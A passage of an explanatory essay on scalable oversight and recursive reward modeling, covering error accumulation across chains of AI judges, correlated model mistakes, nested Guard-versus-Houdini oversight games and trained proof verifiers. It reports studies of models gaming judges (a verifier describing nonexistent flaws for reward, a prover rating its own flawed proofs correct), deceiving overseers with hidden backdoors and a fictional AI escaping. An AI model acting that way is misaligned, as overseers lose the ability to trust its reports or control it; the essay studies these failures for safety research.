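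Kirgis and colleagues saw this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would support the 2018 assumption. They could not confirm it because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. For the same reason, the study does not test whether experts would notice a subtle flaw in a paper that looked good. The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, so their judges did not face an agent trying to fool them.

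There are other reasons for caution. The study covered only two papers. The judges knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the leading researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers published the reviews so that others could check the verdicts, and planned to repeat the test with newer models.

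The study also shows how much work judging can take. Leike had counted 12 hours of reviewing for a NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues thought a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question might not be able to tell whether an AI's finding is correct, new and useful. Their own judges had spent months on the same questions before they read the agents' papers. Grading in this depth takes days, so the study covered only two papers.

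In 2018, "easier" could mean less labor or fewer insights. Judging these papers probably required fewer insights than writing good ones, but it took expert labor, which is more expensive than an agent's. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget. If a hundred such agents each finished a paper every six days, and each paper took an expert two days to judge, a laboratory would need more than 30 experts reviewing every day of the week.

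## Do mistakes grow when each AI helps to judge the next?

Even one level of assisted judging is expensive and unreliable. Recursive reward modeling repeats the process, so one assistant's mistakes can affect the training of the next agent, which then helps people judge the one after that. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether these mistakes accumulate or die out.

### The argument by induction

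Leike and colleagues thought the whole series of agents could be shown to be aligned by induction. In a proof by induction, a mathematician shows that a statement is true for 1, and that if it is true for any number, it is also true for the next. The statement is then true for every natural number. Here, the two steps are to show that $A_1$, which a person trains without help, is aligned, and that if $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, so is the agent $A_k$ that it helps to train.

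"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) names two conditions for this argument: reward modeling has to produce aligned agents, and the accumulated error has to stay within some bound. The rest of the proposal implies several more.

| Premise | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| An unaided person can align $A_1$ | The first assistant is already faulty |
| Reward modeling turns good judgments into an aligned agent | $A_k$ exploits the reward model although the person judged well |
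| Each assistant's task is simpler than the task it helps to judge | People never reach a task that they can judge unaided |
| The division of the judging task omits nothing | Training can change the omitted part arbitrarily |
| An assistant's errors cause only limited errors in the next agent | Agents get worse from level to level |
| The person judges reliably at every level | Accurate help still leads to a wrong verdict |

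The premise about limited errors is necessary because alignment comes in degrees, while a mathematical statement is either true or false. If each step preserves 99% of a desirable quality, about 95% remains after five steps, but only about half remains after 70.

If people divide the judging task among AI assistants and leave out part of it, the omission is particularly hard to notice. Suppose people judge a coding agent's programs using accurate reports on correctness, speed and readability, but no assistant reports on security. Training will tend to remove checks for malicious commands in users' input, because these checks add code and slow the programs down, and none of the reports will reveal the problem.

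People can also combine correct results wrongly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists this as a way for automated alignment research to fail, separate from errors in the individual results. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they have to infer it from many partial tests. In most sciences, later work can correct a wrong inference, but in alignment research a developer might release a misaligned AI before that happens.

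### A small model of the error

A simple formula shows when mistakes accumulate. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its two constants for recursive reward modeling. Let $e_k$ be the share of $A_k$'s work that contains a flaw the user would object to. Then

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + b$$

$b$ is the error each level would add even with a perfect assistant, and $a$ is how strongly the assistant's error carries over to the next agent. $A_1$ has no assistant, so its error is $b$. The table uses $b = 0.02$.

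| Level | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 16% | 99% |

With $a = 0.5$, the error settles at $b/(1-a) = 0.02/0.5 = 4\%$ from any starting point. If $A_1$ had an error of 10%, the next three agents would have errors of 7%, 5.5% and 4.75%. If $a$ is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until the formula no longer applies. Leike expected people to plan perhaps three to five levels by hand, and the difference between the two cases is already large at that depth.

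Reinforcement learning could push $a$ above 1. Suppose an assistant overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 2% of a coding agent's programs before training. Code with the bug still gets good ratings, so if it is easier to write, the agent may learn to include the bug in 20% of its programs.

Other evidence suggests that $a$ could be below 1. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large models often outperformed the small models whose faulty labels they learned from. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A pretrained model tends to find a simple pattern that fits the feedback, and what people meant may be simpler for it to learn than their mistakes. By this reasoning, training should correct scattered mistakes more easily than consistent ones. For example, if labelers consistently rate long answers too highly, the model may learn that longer is better, because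 that is also a simple pattern.

### What the 2018 remedies would change

Leike and colleagues hoped the training process could correct itself, and suggested ensembles, which are groups of agents that do the same job. If three assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Fewer of the assistants' mistakes then reach the person, so $a$ falls. An ensemble of reward models could also reduce $b$. If the models give an unfamiliar outcome different rewards, the agent can ask the person or choose a more cautious action.

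Leike and colleagues also suggested training agents to look for mistakes. An agent that checks the assistant's reports reduces $a$, while one that searches for weaknesses in the new reward model reduces $b$. They compared this search for weaknesses to the work of red teams, which companies use to find security holes. People would review each weakness and add it to the feedback, but the extra feedback might cost more than a laboratory can afford.

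A second agent that criticizes how the judging task is divided reduces $b$ by catching omissions, which do harm even when no assistant makes a mistake. In the coding example, the critic would propose adding a report on security to the list. People can easily judge that suggestion, but it is harder for them to tell whether the list is complete when the critic has nothing more to suggest. The critic may overlook the same things as the agent that wrote the list.

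### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Among the limitations of its August 2022 plan, OpenAI warned that AI assistance could "scale up or amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant. Unlike error that accumulates from one AI to the next, this can happen with a single level of help, because labelers who all use the same assistant may all pick up its bias.

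An ensemble protects against this only if its members make different mistakes. Copies of one language model have the same parameters, learned from the same text and feedback. Running the model again changes some random choices of words but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

The mathematics project *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) runs its proof checker eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass it. Suppose the checker can never detect 10% of flaws and misses each of the others half the time. A single check then misses 55% of flaws. Eight checks together miss just over 10%, but running more would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining flaws are ones the checker can never detect.

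Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

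Researchers have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. If the models had made independent mistakes, and each had been right only 75% of the time, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

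The models' confidence may not reveal these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. This comparison used only 46 questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

Shared errors matter most when one model judges another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers they didn't know as wrong. Underrating matters more in recursive reward modeling, where the agent is usually more capable than the assistant.

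In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. All nine favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers also found that a strong model learned more from a weak one when the two differed more, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A laboratory that always picks the best available model as its assistant may therefore reduce the variety its ensembles depend on.

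### How far can a chain of overseers go?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what they call nested oversight. A trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They treated each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to detect or stop bad behavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. If their skill ratings in the game are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

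$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 10 games in 11. A Guard's skill at the game may differ from its general ability, and may improve faster or more slowly. In the model, the whole chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the researchers multiplied its chances of winning at each step.

Adding steps reduces the difference in ability at each step but creates more opportunities to fail. To see how these effects balance, suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point adds one point of skill in either role.

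| Guard's advantage when general ability is equal | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| 400 points | 36.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% |

The chain is useful only if the game favors the Guard, which is close to the 2018 assumption that judging is easier than doing. The example shows that a slight advantage isn't enough. With a 200-point advantage, the second step adds only about three percentage points, and a third makes the result worse.

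Engels and colleagues estimated real advantages by having language models play four games. They then calculated the best chain for overseeing an AI 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
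| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time. In the others, a random player almost never wins.

The researchers calculated these numbers for a whole chain from single steps, which were all the models played. Engels and colleagues noted that real steps may depend on each other, which could either compound errors or reduce them. Their model also allows no recovery after a failed step, while the small error model with $a = 0.5$ lets later levels correct much of what went wrong earlier. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive but not trained to, and people would have found many of their backdoors obvious. The low success rates are a reason to test a chain carefully before relying on it, but they don't predict how a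 real one would perform.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this stays true at higher levels of critique. A first-level critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, explains which reasoning is better, and gives an answer. A second-level critic reads the question, both answers and two such critiques. A third-level critic also reads two critiques of those critiques.

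The researchers recruited 32 college graduates and first had them judge each other's work. On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 82.5%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. Much of this gain came from the additional work, since a majority vote among several original answers, which took about as much effort as a third-level critique, already reached 86%. The critiques still added eight points, and the third level took people no longer than answering the question did.

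The results were less clear when people judged AI work, the case that matters for oversight. The researchers chose mathematics and English questions on which the AI did better than the participants, and used a small and a large Qwen model.

| Questions and model | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, large model | 69% | 70% | 66% |
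| English, small model | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, large model | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People did better with the AI's answers or critiques than alone. But the third level was worse than the second in three of the four cases. If each set again had 64 questions, these declines are only one to three questions, so they are weak evidence that deeper critiques do harm. The declines also give little support to the claim that each level is easier than the last.

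When AI models did all the judging, most gained little from further levels. On hard questions where both answers were wrong, a critic based on Gemma 2, a small Google model, found the right answer 14% of the time. When both critiques at the next level were wrong, it reached the right answer only 5% of the time, and at the third level 3%. A Qwen model recovered in less than 2% of cases at every level. For mistakes that both inputs share, $a$ is therefore close to 1, since almost nothing corrects them. The researchers had not trained these models as critics, so better critics might recover more often.

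### Chains with trained judges

Some of the best evidence on trained judges comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to judge the proofs, and a third to judge those judgments.

Experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict their scores. It could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score but describing a flaw that didn't exist. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether a reported flaw exists and justifies the score. The verifier's reward then also depended on the meta-verifier's assessment. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were no less accurate. However,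 the meta-verifier produced these quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

The proof writer then learned from the verifier's scores. As it improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so DeepSeek repeated the cycle with new labels for the verifier. In the last two rounds, software produced all the labels by running the verifier many times and having the meta-verifier vote on each reported flaw. If no check found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. A proof with a flaw that the verifier always misses would therefore be labeled correct in the next round, and such errors could accumulate.

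Mistakes do not seem to have accumulated much. Shao and colleagues reported that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. Experts also graded the final model's proofs on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and gave it 118 of 120 points. The best human score was 90, though the model had a lot of computing time.

The project also shows why it is useful to train judges separately, even when the models are closely related. The proof writer started as a copy of the verifier. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one attempt, it often rated the proof correct even though the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek then rewarded it for reporting its mistakes.

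This is encouraging evidence for trained judges, but proofs are an unusually favorable case. Experts can agree on whether a step is valid, and they supplied the labels for the earlier rounds. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* also learns from the scores of a second judge, which compares the verifier's analyses with expert answers, and alignment research often has no such answers.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a longer chain in which each student model becomes the teacher of a larger one. The models learn strategy games such as chess, and the chain runs from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The largest model scored 38.1 when trained directly on the smallest one's labels and 39.1 when trained through the chain, so the intermediate teachers did no harm but added very little. When a trained filter selected which of each teacher's labels to use, the score rose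 to 48.2, higher than the score from training on correct labels.

The filter works like a smaller $a$, because it removes many of the teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them. But the researchers had a large database of chess games to train the filter on. As in OpenAI's 2023 chess experiment, each model also replaced the judge instead of helping a person.

### The person at the base

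Keeping a person in the chain adds a safeguard only if that person's judgment stays reliable. In the induction argument, the person helps judge the agent at every step, not just the first. Their mistakes are therefore part of $b$ each time, and they may repeat the same mistake at every level.

Their judgment may also get worse as the tasks become less familiar. Suppose $a$ is still 0.5, but $b$ rises by two percentage points per level, from 2% to 4% to 6% and so on. The agents' errors are then 2%, 5%, 8.5%, 12% and 16%. They keep rising, although each agent inherits only half of its assistant's error.

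Wei Dai's 2018 objection that human judgment is only known to be safe in a narrow range of situations therefore matters for the whole scheme. Leike placed the problem outside the paper's scope. But he added in the discussion under Vika's forum post that people in the loop have to be aligned themselves, or at least notice when their judgment is unreliable and then ask for more assistance or use another procedure.

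Asking for more assistance helps someone who knows they are confused, but not someone who feels sure of a mistaken judgment. A capable assistant might make that person feel surer. Dai could accept a narrower version of Leike's position, in which researchers first learn to align an agent with a user they assume is safe, then apply what they learn to the full problem. But he wanted them to say clearly what would remain unsolved, so that alignment did not seem easier than it is.

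In the same discussion, Christiano questioned whether the process had to begin with a person. He thought iterated amplification might instead start from a simple core of "corrigible" reasoning, meaning reasoning that accepts correction. People would use the resulting systems but would not be the starting point for training them. Someone would still have to show that the core was safe, since every later step would depend on it.
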